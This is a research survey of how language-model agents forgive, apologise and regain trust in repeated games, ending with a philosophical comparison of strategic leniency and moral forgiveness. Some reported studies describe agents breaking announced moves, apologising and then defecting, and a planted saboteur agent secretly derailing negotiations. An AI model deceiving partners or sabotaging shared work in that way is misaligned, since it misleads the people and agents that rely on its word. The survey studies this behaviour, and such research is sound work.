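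One would expect this if many of the cooperative strategies are as prone to feuds as TFT. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions this possibility, but neither experiment tested it by flipping one move between two cooperating strategies and recording what followed. The strategies are public, so someone could still run this test.

The attitude labels are a poor substitute for such a test. A strategy written to be cooperative might forgive every defection, forgive some or copy them all. Aggressive strategies can also be fairly cooperative. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote aggressive strategies from the direct prompt, two of them averaged 1.00 points a round with each other, which means constant mutual defection. After self-criticism, the rewritten versions averaged 2.43, so they must have cooperated much of the time. They may have become more willing to resume cooperation after a defection, or they may have stopped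 defecting first.

### Other measures of forgiveness

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, define forgivingness as the share of an opponent's defections after which a player cooperates in the next round. This measures leniency, since a player that retaliates once and then makes peace scores zero. They entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, in matches of 50 rounds or an unknown length. They conclude that the models performed at least as well as the best classical strategies and were nice, provocable and generous. But they give no forgivingness scores and do not name the models, so nobody can compare the models' generosity with the theoretical limits.

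In a second experiment, the opponent changed its strategy partway through a match. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in their results table the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adapt and people 5.4. The experiment had only ten human participants, so the comparison would be weak even if the two statements agreed.

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is a larger study that compares seven recent models over more than 200,000 decisions. Cuhel and colleagues report that the models differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited others in repeated games, and that the same instruction to be rational moved some model families in opposite directions. Using five to ten test scenarios, they could still account for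 about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new ones. A short test could therefore help someone choose a model for a task that involves repeated dealings, but it would not be reliable enough to use alone.

### Repetition compared with other ways to sustain cooperation

Forgiveness is needed only where cooperation depends on how the players respond to each other. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with arrangements that rely less on retaliation. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and shared interests conflict. They told every model to maximise its own points.

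In the repeated games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. Players could delegate their moves to a mediator, which followed a published rule, and a contract set payments between players based on their moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

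In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | Not calculated |
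| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition did worse than mediators and contracts in the mixed group but almost as well after selection, when its score was near-perfect. That score is not evidence that the surviving models forgave, because moves never flipped and two Grim players would therefore have scored 1. Tewolde and colleagues use strategies like Grim to prove that all these arrangements except the simpler kind of record can support full cooperation.

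Changing partners made the models much harsher. After seeing that a new partner had defected in its previous round, they defected 80–100% of the time, though that partner may only have been retaliating against someone else. Only the fuller records showed whether this was so, but the models cooperated even less when they had them. Contracts and mediators avoid the problem by making defection unattractive, so players have less to forgive.

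### Do newer models cooperate less?

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a new generation of language models still tends to cooperate. When populations began with equal numbers of each type of strategy and there was no noise, aggressive strategies won 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also won 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Payne and Alloui-Cros found more cooperation in newer models. In matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperation rose from 63% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 85% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 81% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88% with GPT-4o mini. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports that larger models defected less than smaller ones from the same series, though this compares models by size rather than generation.

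Other findings suggest the opposite. Tewolde and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models trained to reason cooperated less and took more advantage of others' contributions. In their own single-round games, the recent models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Fontana and colleagues had earlier found Llama 3 more exploitative than Llama 2.

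Much of the conflict disappears when the games are separated by whether cooperating raised a model's own score. It never does in a single round, and it didn't in Fontana and colleagues' games, where opponents moved at random and defecting did not affect their later moves. In repeated games against opponents that respond, cooperation usually does raise the score, and there the newer models mostly cooperated. The recent models in CoopEval cooperated in some games and defected in others. Models that understood incentives better would produce this pattern even if they valued cooperation the same amount as older models. No experiment has tested this explanation by running several generations of models through all of these designs.

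Reasoning before each move may matter less than the dispute implies. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without, a negligible difference given that they ran each pairing only three times.

The experiments also measure different things. Zúñiga Bolívar's models wrote cooperative strategies because they were prompted to. These strategies often won, which shows that they did well against the aggressive ones, but not that the models would have cooperated unprompted. Cooperative strategies would also win often if a model were bad at writing aggressive ones.

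Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write selfish or collective strategies for games with many players. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. The experiments compared three current models and no older ones, although Zúñiga Bolívar cites them as evidence that newer models do worse.

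The rules of these games explain much of the selfishness. In one game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it to a pool, which doubles it and shares it equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated, not who did, so they cannot retaliate against a defector without hurting the cooperators too, or forgive one player in particular.

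A model's maker predicts its cooperation and forgiveness no more reliably than its age does. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the most cooperative of three models and GPT-4o as the least, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer ones. Two Claude models differed more sharply in forgiveness. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63% of the defections against it in Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after a defection in Pal and colleagues' original test.

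## Negotiation, apology and regained trust among language models

In most of the games so far, a player could respond to a defection only by cooperating or defecting. Language models can also promise to cooperate, complain about a broken promise, apologise, or offer to make up for what they did. Researchers have begun to record what happens afterwards.

### Bargaining and concessions

Much of this research concerns negotiation. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. People from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o mini, and every agent negotiated with every other. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, covering a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents whose prompts stressed warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often than cold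 ones but got less from those deals.

A warm agent that concedes after a hard offer is not forgiving the other side. An agent can forgive, in the strategic sense, only if the other side has stopped cooperating or broken an agreement, and the agent later has a chance to cooperate with it again. A buyer who offers very little for a chair has done neither, and a seller who then lowers the price probably does so because a poor deal is better than none. The agents in the competition had no continuing relationship in which one could wrong another and meet it again, so the results don't show whether warm agents are also forgiving.

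The same problem limits other negotiation studies. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform where models bargain over several turns. In one of its games, a version of the ultimatum game, players argue over how to split a sum of money. The rules permit stingy offers, so making one is not a breach. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine language models into a simulated market of carriers and shippers, each for 40 negotiation days in each role. The days were independent, and because the rules let an agent's offers move in only one direction, an agent that conceded may have just been following the rules.

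Hard offers can have longer-lasting consequences when the same parties keep meeting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents through 20 consecutive negotiations. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, and they carried only these scores into the next one.

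Low trust made agents reject deals that were good enough for them. In the main experiments, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, agents accepted 46–58% of acceptable offers from proposers they trusted, but only 19–42% from proposers they distrusted. In most conditions, the distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur. But when Gemini scored trust with a fixed set of criteria, only 27–30% of its votes on distrusted proposers concerned the saboteur. Most of the others concerned honest agents instructed to bargain hard.

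Under two of the three scoring methods, a distrusted agent could in principle have regained trust quickly. These methods set the new score at 70% of the old one plus 30% of the rating for the latest negotiation. An agent with a score of 0.2 would reach 0.61 after two negotiations with perfect ratings, and Sarker and colleagues count anything above 0.55 as high trust. However, the saboteur never reformed, so nobody knows whether the others would have rated it that highly or accepted its offers again.

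### Broken promises

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe just before the First World War, seems a better place to look, since *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes its essence as forming and betraying alliances. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a system that lets any language model play. After each round of talks, the system prompts the agent to record which moves it has agreed to, whether it intends to keep the agreement, and how it rates each other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

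Researchers could use such records to measure how often a betrayed agent later calls its betrayer a friend. This would still be weak evidence of forgiveness, since two powers may ally again only because a third has become more dangerous to both.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured what happens to trust after a broken promise. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and saw these ratings again when planning the next round.

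In one game, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner always gains by ordering the expensive one. In another game, agents can put tokens into a shared pool, which rewards those who contribute nothing. The table compares the first and last rounds for groups in which every agent is the same model.

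| Group and game | Agents that broke their announcement | Average trust | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared bill | 100% → 21% | 1.00 → 2.92 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, shared bill | 96% → 98% | 1.15 → 1.08 | 2.96 → 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared pool | 100% → 8% | 1.00 → 4.19 | 5.00 → 6.07 |

Trust and cooperation each occurred without the other. The Claude agents in the first row at first broke every announcement but soon became much more honest. This raised trust, but their payoffs show that they kept ordering the expensive meal. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 did the same, and their average trust reached about 4 out of 5 without any cooperation. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one. They cooperated in almost every round while giving each other close to the lowest possible trust rating.

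In this experiment, regained trust means that an agent's announcements have become reliable, even if it announces that it will defect. Only the last row looks like a return to cooperation, because payoffs rose along with trust after every agent broke its word in the first round. Even there, the agents may have been learning which choices raise their payoffs rather than forgiving each other. An agent also cannot forgive one member in particular by contributing to a shared pool, because contributions benefit every member. A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), studies promises in one-round games, where agents cannot respond to a broken promise.

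Models can also express grudges in conversation. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, had small open models play GPT-4.1 mini in 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and a short conversation before each choice. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Talk of friendship tended to accompany cooperation, while talk of money and vengeance was more common when someone defected. But the models played characters the researchers had written, such as a trusting student who forgives easily and a man who retaliates if betrayed, so any forgiveness that followed from these descriptions was not emergent.

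### One betrayal and one conciliatory move

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly chose how much to produce. Each unit earned 15 points minus the two agents' total production. If each agent does the best it can against the other, both produce 5 units and earn 25 points. They would earn 28.1 each if both cut production to 3.75. The agents started at 5, one cut its production to 4 in round 2, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75.

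The researchers then controlled one of the agents. In round 6 they made it produce 5.625 units, the most profitable response to the other agent's 3.75, and the other agent retaliated by raising its production to 5. In round 7 they cut the controlled agent's production to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

The agent returned to cooperation, but it was not lenient, since it punished the first betrayal. Because the agents choose simultaneously, each reply presumably came one round after the move that prompted it. If so, the agent lost 7.0 points from the betrayal compared with steady cooperation, then gained 9.4 from the betrayer's conciliatory cut, made while the agent was still retaliating. It had therefore more than recovered its loss before it cooperated again. The test doesn't show whether the agent would have resumed cooperating if the betrayer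 had only gone back to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues call the cut in production an apology, though it involved no words. Their example of a cooperative prompt, written for a related bidding game, includes instructions to match low bids and to punish an opponent that exploits the agent. If the agent in this test had similar instructions, its forgiveness came at least partly from the prompt. The agent cooperated less as the ten-round game neared its end, producing 4.5 units in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10.

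### Apologies in words

In November 2026, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, reported an experiment on what language models do after they apologise. They tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Like Pal and colleagues, they specified the outcome of the previous round instead of letting the agents produce it. Each test had four steps:

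1. Both copies learn what each of them supposedly did in a round of the prisoner's dilemma.
2. Each decides whether to apologise. If it does, it writes a message of up to 30 words. It also picks a reason for its decision from a list that includes remorse, repairing trust and future benefit.
3. Each sees the other's decision, message and reason.
4. Each chooses its move for the next round, and the test ends.

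The experiment produced 8,640 two-agent records. In 7,680 of them, the prompt also included a description of an earlier round and who had apologised after it. Another 480 included no history, and in the last 480 an agent could add compensation to its apology.

The researchers gave the agents penalties instead of points, using three sets of penalties. The last column of the table shows the limit on generosity for each set, calculated from the formula by assuming a long game.

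| Set | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Share of defections a player can safely forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 67% |
| Mild | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 75% |
| Harsh | 5 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

In the harsh set, unlike the other two, players gain nothing by ending a feud. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average a penalty of 5, exactly what they would get by always cooperating. Most of the results below combine all three sets, so they mix situations in which forgiving improves the players' outcomes with one in which it doesn't.

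GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not the other copy had defected too, and rarely otherwise. When the prompt described an earlier round, they were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting the other copy than after being exploited. The difference was only 14 points for Claude. Mistral was 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited than after exploiting the other copy.

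Claude was much more likely to apologise if its partner had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised after the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their own defections regardless of this history.

### What the apologiser and the victim did next

After a one-sided defection, the defector's next move tests contrition and the victim's tests leniency. The table covers the cases where the defector apologised.

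| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always acted on their apologies, but their victims often retaliated anyway. The apologiser then became the victim, as in a feud between two tit-for-tat (TFT) players. If these rates held in every later round, two copies of GPT-5.5 would take about 1.6 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, and two copies of Gemini about 2.2. But the experiment stopped after one move, and an agent might behave differently just after its apology has been met with retaliation.

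These victims were far more lenient than the models in Pal and colleagues' original test, where only Llama ever cooperated after being exploited. The apologies are one possible explanation, but the models were also newer, the penalties were different, and the prompts named the prisoner's dilemma.

After mutual defection, copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini returned to cooperation at least 99% of the time. They had almost always apologised first, but the apologies may not have been necessary, since GPT-5 also returned to cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test without any messages.

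Testing whether apologies make a difference requires cases without them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never defected without apologizing afterward, while Claude and Mistral did so more often.

| Situation | With an apology: this copy cooperated / the other did | Without an apology: this copy cooperated / the other did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had exploited the other copy | 73% / 76% | 41% / 46% |
| Both Claude copies had defected | 79% / 87% | 51% / 62% |
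| Both Mistral copies had defected | 49% / 50% | 94% / 76% |

When Claude apologised for a defection, both copies were more likely to cooperate, whereas when Mistral did, both were less likely to. After being exploited, however, even Claude cooperated less often if it apologised (48% of the time) than if it didn't (68%). When one copy of Mistral had exploited the other and the prompt gave no history, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 cases.

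Ufeoshi and colleagues did not assign apologies at random, so these differences don't show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. Whatever led a copy of Claude to apologise may also have made it more likely to cooperate, and may have had the same effect on its partner, which was the same model facing the same situation. A stronger test would add or remove apologies at random and compare the victims' next moves.

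An apology without compensation is what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as costless, non-binding communication that has no direct effect on payoffs. The paper notes that cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests are similar enough. But an agent that plans to defect again can apologise as easily as one that plans to cooperate. The agents' stated reasons did not separate these two kinds of agent either. When the defector gave repairing trust as its reason, 74% of Claude pairs cooperated in the next round, compared with 23% of Mistral pairs.

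Confusion may explain some of the mismatch between words and actions. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and a few messages mixed these up. In one case, Claude told its partner that they should both cooperate by choosing Option A, and both then defected. An agent that makes this mistake may defect while trying to keep its promise. Ufeoshi and colleagues chose such exchanges as illustrations and did not count how often they occurred.

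### Apologies with compensation

In the last 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other agent's penalty. After a one-sided defection, for example, the defector could take 5 of the victim's 10 penalty points, leaving both with 5. The table shows the results when the defector took on some of the victim's points.

| Model | Defectors that paid | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
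|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

The most suggestive result comes from Gemini. All 30 of its defectors apologised and then cooperated, whether or not they paid. All 8 victims that received a payment also cooperated, but only 4 of the 22 that received nothing did. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It doesn't prove that the payments caused the victims to cooperate, because the defectors chose whether to pay, and those that did may also have written more persuasive messages.

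Claude showed the opposite pattern. Both copies cooperated after 3 of the 14 apologies with a payment and 9 of the 16 without one, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Mistral's defectors always paid, and all but one of their victims defected anyway. In the evolutionary model of apology, by contrast, victims had to accept any apology that was costly enough.

Mistral was also the only model that paid after mutual defection. It paid 2 points on average, and both copies defected again in 21 of 30 cases. If both copies pay the same amount, the payments cancel out.

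The researchers decided which agents had the option to pay, so comparing the two experiments partly avoids the problem that agents chose for themselves whether to apologize. When compensation was possible, GPT-5.5 cooperated in 58 of the 60 cases (97%) in which it had been exploited, compared with 66% after apologies in the first experiment. Gemini cooperated in only 21 of 60 (35%), compared with 46%. The option may have made GPT-5.5 more lenient, but it did not make Gemini more lenient overall, perhaps because Gemini's defectors seldom used it. The comparison is rough because most records in the first experiment also described an earlier round, and none in the second did.

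### Trust in a partner that makes mistakes

The experiment on apologies ends after one further move, so it cannot show how long distrust lasts. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tracked distrust over a series of games, and measured trust by how much an agent paid to check its partner's work rather than by what the agent said.

Four agents have to find a four-part password, and each can solve one part. In each round an agent can do nothing, pay one of its four coins to check another agent's part, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Three agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script that determined which games it answered wrongly. The others had to infer its errors from conflicting answers or from the death of a volunteer.

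An agent that checks a lot may distrust its partner or just be cautious by nature. Chen therefore compared each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which the fourth agent's answer was correct.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
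|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked a reliable partner much less than they checked a stranger. A single error in the first game reduced this trust by very different amounts across the models. Over the next ten games, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory, while Sonnet's average was the same as with a partner that never erred. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed their checks at the agent that had failed. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that agent, up from 7% without memory. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team.

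Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models came to trust a partner with a clean record within a few games. If the partner began with an error, trust returned gradually, and by the eleventh game most models were still checking that partner more than they checked a reliable one.

Trust could have recovered slowly even if the models held nothing like a grudge. An observer that starts with no opinion about a partner's reliability and only counts right and wrong answers would, by a standard formula, estimate the chance that the next answer is right as (right answers + 1)/(all answers + 2). After four right answers, this estimate is 5/6. If the first answer was wrong, the observer needs nine right answers to reach the same estimate, so regaining trust would take more than twice as long as forming it.

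The effect of when errors occur is harder to explain by counting them. Chen compared a partner that was wrong in games 1 and 2 with one that was wrong in games 1 and 5. Although the second partner had erred more recently, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the first and 24% at the second. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models carry their experience forward as a short story about the partner, and that two errors in a row make a clearer story than two separate ones.

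The comparison slightly exaggerates this effect because the averages for the second partner include games 2 to 4, when it had made only one error. If Opus checked it in those games as often as it checked a partner with one early error, the later figure would be about 43%, reducing the gap from 16 points to about 10. Sonnet's gap is too large to explain this way. The total number of checks was almost the same for both partners, so the errors in a row changed whom the models checked but barely changed how much they checked overall.

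The timing of the errors also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Chen compared a partner that made two errors in a row at the start with one that made them after three correct games. By the end of the series, Opus aimed fewer of its checks at the partner with the good start (39% compared with 55%), while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of theirs at that partner.

Renewed trust of this kind differs from forgiving a defection. The fourth agent gained nothing from a wrong answer, and the others only had to estimate how likely it was to be right the next time, for which a run of correct answers is direct evidence. A defector has shown what it will do when it can gain at its partner's expense. A run of cooperation is weaker evidence of how it will act next, because an agent that means to defect again may cooperate until it has more to gain. Checking also differs from retaliation because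 it costs the checker a coin and takes nothing from the partner, so an agent that stops checking isn't giving up a punishment.

Forgiveness and trust can occur separately. An agent can be certain that its partner is competent and still refuse to cooperate with it after a betrayal. A generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player forgives a fixed share of defections without judging whether its partner has become more trustworthy.

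## Strategic leniency and moral forgiveness

Like a person who forgives, a player that returns to cooperation stops punishing the other side for a past defection. Philosophers think forgiveness requires more than this change in conduct, but they disagree about how much more. Only some of their accounts allow that an agent without feelings could forgive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, a victim in the standard case forgives a wrongdoer for a particular act while still judging that the act was wrong and the wrongdoer was to blame. A quarrel can also end because the victim learns that the act was justified, accepts an excuse for it, or forgets it, but most philosophers don't count any of these as forgiveness. Some psychologists use a looser definition, under which getting over the wrong is enough.

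### What a forgiver gives up

Modern accounts of forgiveness usually start from two sermons of 1726 by the English clergyman Joseph Butler. In *Sermon VIII. Upon Resentment and Forgiveness of injuries*, Butler distinguishes sudden anger from settled resentment. Any hurt can set off sudden anger, which infants and animals feel too, but only an apparent wrong provokes settled resentment. People would think someone mad for calmly resenting a harm that did not look like a wrong. Butler considers resentment useful because the fear of it restrains people from injuring one another.

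In *Sermon IX. Upon Resentment and Forgiveness of injuries*, Butler describes revenge as something very like a feud between two tit-for-tat players. Retaliation provokes resentment in its target, who retaliates in turn, and each side, partial to itself, sees the injury it suffered as larger than it was. The original victim can end up as the worse offender. Butler's remedy is to keep resentment from destroying goodwill towards the offender. A person can forgive in this sense and still feel some resentment, just as parents are often angry with children they love.

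Later philosophers have often taken Butler to demand more. *Forgiveness and resentment* (1988), the first chapter of Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton's book *Forgiveness and Mercy*, credits Butler with the view that forgiving means forswearing resentment altogether. Murphy and Hampton add that the forgiver needs moral reasons for doing so, such as that the wrongdoer has suffered enough, or that two parents should forgive each other for the sake of their children. Hampton also thinks the forgiver stops seeing the wrongdoer as rotten and comes to see a decent person with whom a relationship is possible.

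Strawson (1962) argues in *Freedom and Resentment* that resentment is a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference, and that it presupposes a demand for some goodwill. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. A wrongdoer who asks for forgiveness admits that the attitude behind the act deserved resentment and disowns that attitude. The victim who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment.

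The hardest part of explaining forgiveness is showing how a victim can drop resentment without dropping the judgments that justified it. Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, lists three such judgments: that the act was a serious wrong, that the wrongdoer can be expected not to do such things, and that the victim ought not to be wronged. A victim who stops feeling resentment by giving up any of these has not truly forgiven. For instance, a victim who thinks "you can't expect any better of her" has lowered the offender's standing instead of forgiving her.

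Hieronymi's solution is that resentment protests a claim implied by the past act. Until someone acknowledges the wrong, the act still implies that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. Resentment depends on a fourth judgment, that this claim is a threat. An offender who sincerely apologises no longer supports the claim, so the victim can give up the fourth judgment, and the resentment with it, while keeping the other three. The forgiver also agrees to bear the damage without demanding retribution. Hieronymi separates forgiveness from trust, since a victim can believe that an apology is sincere and still doubt that the offender will manage to behave better.

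Rival accounts treat forgiving as closer to cancelling a debt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nelkin suggests that the forgiver releases the wrongdoer from the obligation to keep apologising and making amends, while Warmke suggests that the forgiver takes on an obligation to stop blaming. A victim who forgives and later seeks revenge would then wrong the original wrongdoer. Critics reply that people forgive the dead, who have no obligations left to cancel, and that many victims sincerely say "I forgive you" but then find that they have not forgiven.

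On most of these views, a return to cooperation is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral forgiveness. A frightened victim may go back to dealing with an offender while still resenting them, and a victim who forgives a dangerous offender may refuse ever to deal with them again. Many philosophers, though not all, also think that a victim can forgive and still punish.

### Five conditions

The accounts disagree in detail, but they suggest five conditions against which to test a strategy or a language model:

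1. The act was a wrong, and not an accident or a justified act.
2. Whoever did it was responsible for it.
3. The victim gives up an attitude such as resentment or, on the debt view, a claim against the wrongdoer.
4. The victim does so for reasons of the right kind.
5. When forgiving, the victim still remembers the act and judges it a wrong.

The table applies them to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), and the language models in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment. Some of these models often cooperated after a copy of themselves had exploited them and then apologised.

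| Condition | GTFT | WSLS | Language model that cooperates after an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | Sees only that the other defected | Sees only the last round's outcome | Could take account of the difference, but nobody varied it |
| A responsible wrongdoer | Treats every source of defections alike | Cannot tell which side defected first | Unclear |
| An attitude or claim given up | None | None | Unknown |
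| Reasons of the right kind | A random draw | A low payoff | Perhaps the apology |
| Memory of the wrong | One round | One round | As long as the prompt contains it |

GTFT falls short of moral forgiveness most clearly because it does not forgive for reasons. It may let one defection pass and punish an identical one only because a random number differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim whose resentment vanishes after a fall and a blow to the head, which most philosophers would not call forgiving. A designer may have an excellent reason to set q at one third, but that reason supports the policy as a whole and does not favour sparing any particular defection over another.

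Another difficulty with WSLS is that it does not distinguish the victim of a defection from the offender. When two WSLS players recover from a mistake, both return to cooperation because mutual defection gave them low payoffs, not because one forgave the other. WSLS also keeps exploiting a player that does not retaliate, so it responds to forgiveness with further defection.

Neither rule keeps a record of a defection for long. Once two GTFT players have both cooperated in a round, they play on exactly as if neither had ever defected. *To Blame or to Forgive?*, an article on criminal justice, quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Lucy Allais, who describes forgiveness as "wiping the slate clean". Allais means that the victim remains aware of the wrong but no longer lets it affect how they feel about the offender as a person, whereas the GTFT player no longer has any record of the defection.

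Contrite TFT comes closer to the first condition than either of them, because it tracks each player's standing and so distinguishes unprovoked defections from justified retaliation. But it punishes an unprovoked defection and restores the offender's standing when the offender cooperates in return. If the defection is treated as a debt, the offender has repaid it, whereas a victim who forgives a debt gives up repayment.

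For language models, the table contains more gaps than failures. The models may have cooperated after an apology partly because of it, and Brookes argues in *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness* that forgiveness is appropriate only when it rests on genuine remorse, a sincere apology and, where suitable, recompense and changed behaviour. Ufeoshi and colleagues asked the models why they did or did not apologise, but the answers don't show why a victim cooperated afterwards. The evolutionary model of apology gives even less evidence, because it has a built-in rule that an agent always accepts a sufficiently costly apology.

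Forgiveness requires a responsible wrongdoer, so it also depends on what the other player is. Strawson contrasts ordinary personal relationships with an "objective attitude", in which one sees a person as something to manage, treat or train. People tend to adopt it towards small children and the severely deranged. It leaves room for pity and even some kinds of love, but not for resentment or forgiveness. Game theorists take much the same view of an opponent when they choose q to make cooperation its most profitable reply. If the opponent is a simple program, the objective attitude may be correct. Butler thought settled anger at an inanimate thing was absurd, and there would be equally little to forgive in such a program.

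### Forgiving or excusing

The most serious difficulty is that lenient players in a population of partner strategies are excusing mistakes rather than forgiving wrongs. Nobody in such a population deliberately defects first, and the only reason to set q above zero is that players make mistakes. Strawson's first examples of pleas that remove resentment are "He didn't mean to" and "He didn't know", and Hieronymi distinguishes forgiving someone from absolving them of culpability, which is excusing them.

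Butler anticipated this point. He thought that most long enmities involve some misunderstanding on at least one side. Making allowance for it is no sign of meekness, in his view, because common sense recommends it even to bad people as a way to avoid misjudging the situation. This describes GTFT's generosity well and explains why a purely selfish player would want it.

Several findings about leniency show reasonable responses to a possible excuse rather than clear cases of moral forgiveness. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating with a program that had defected once. Many of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

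One might object that most of the defections a GTFT player lets pass are not mistakes. Suppose two of these players, with q = 1/3, are cooperating when one defects by accident. The other lets it pass with probability 1/3 and otherwise retaliates. The first player then has the same choice about the retaliation, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2.

Each accident therefore leads to two deliberate defections on average. The feud ends when one player does not retaliate against a defection. That defection is the original accident only a third of the time, and otherwise it is a retaliation required by the other player's rule.

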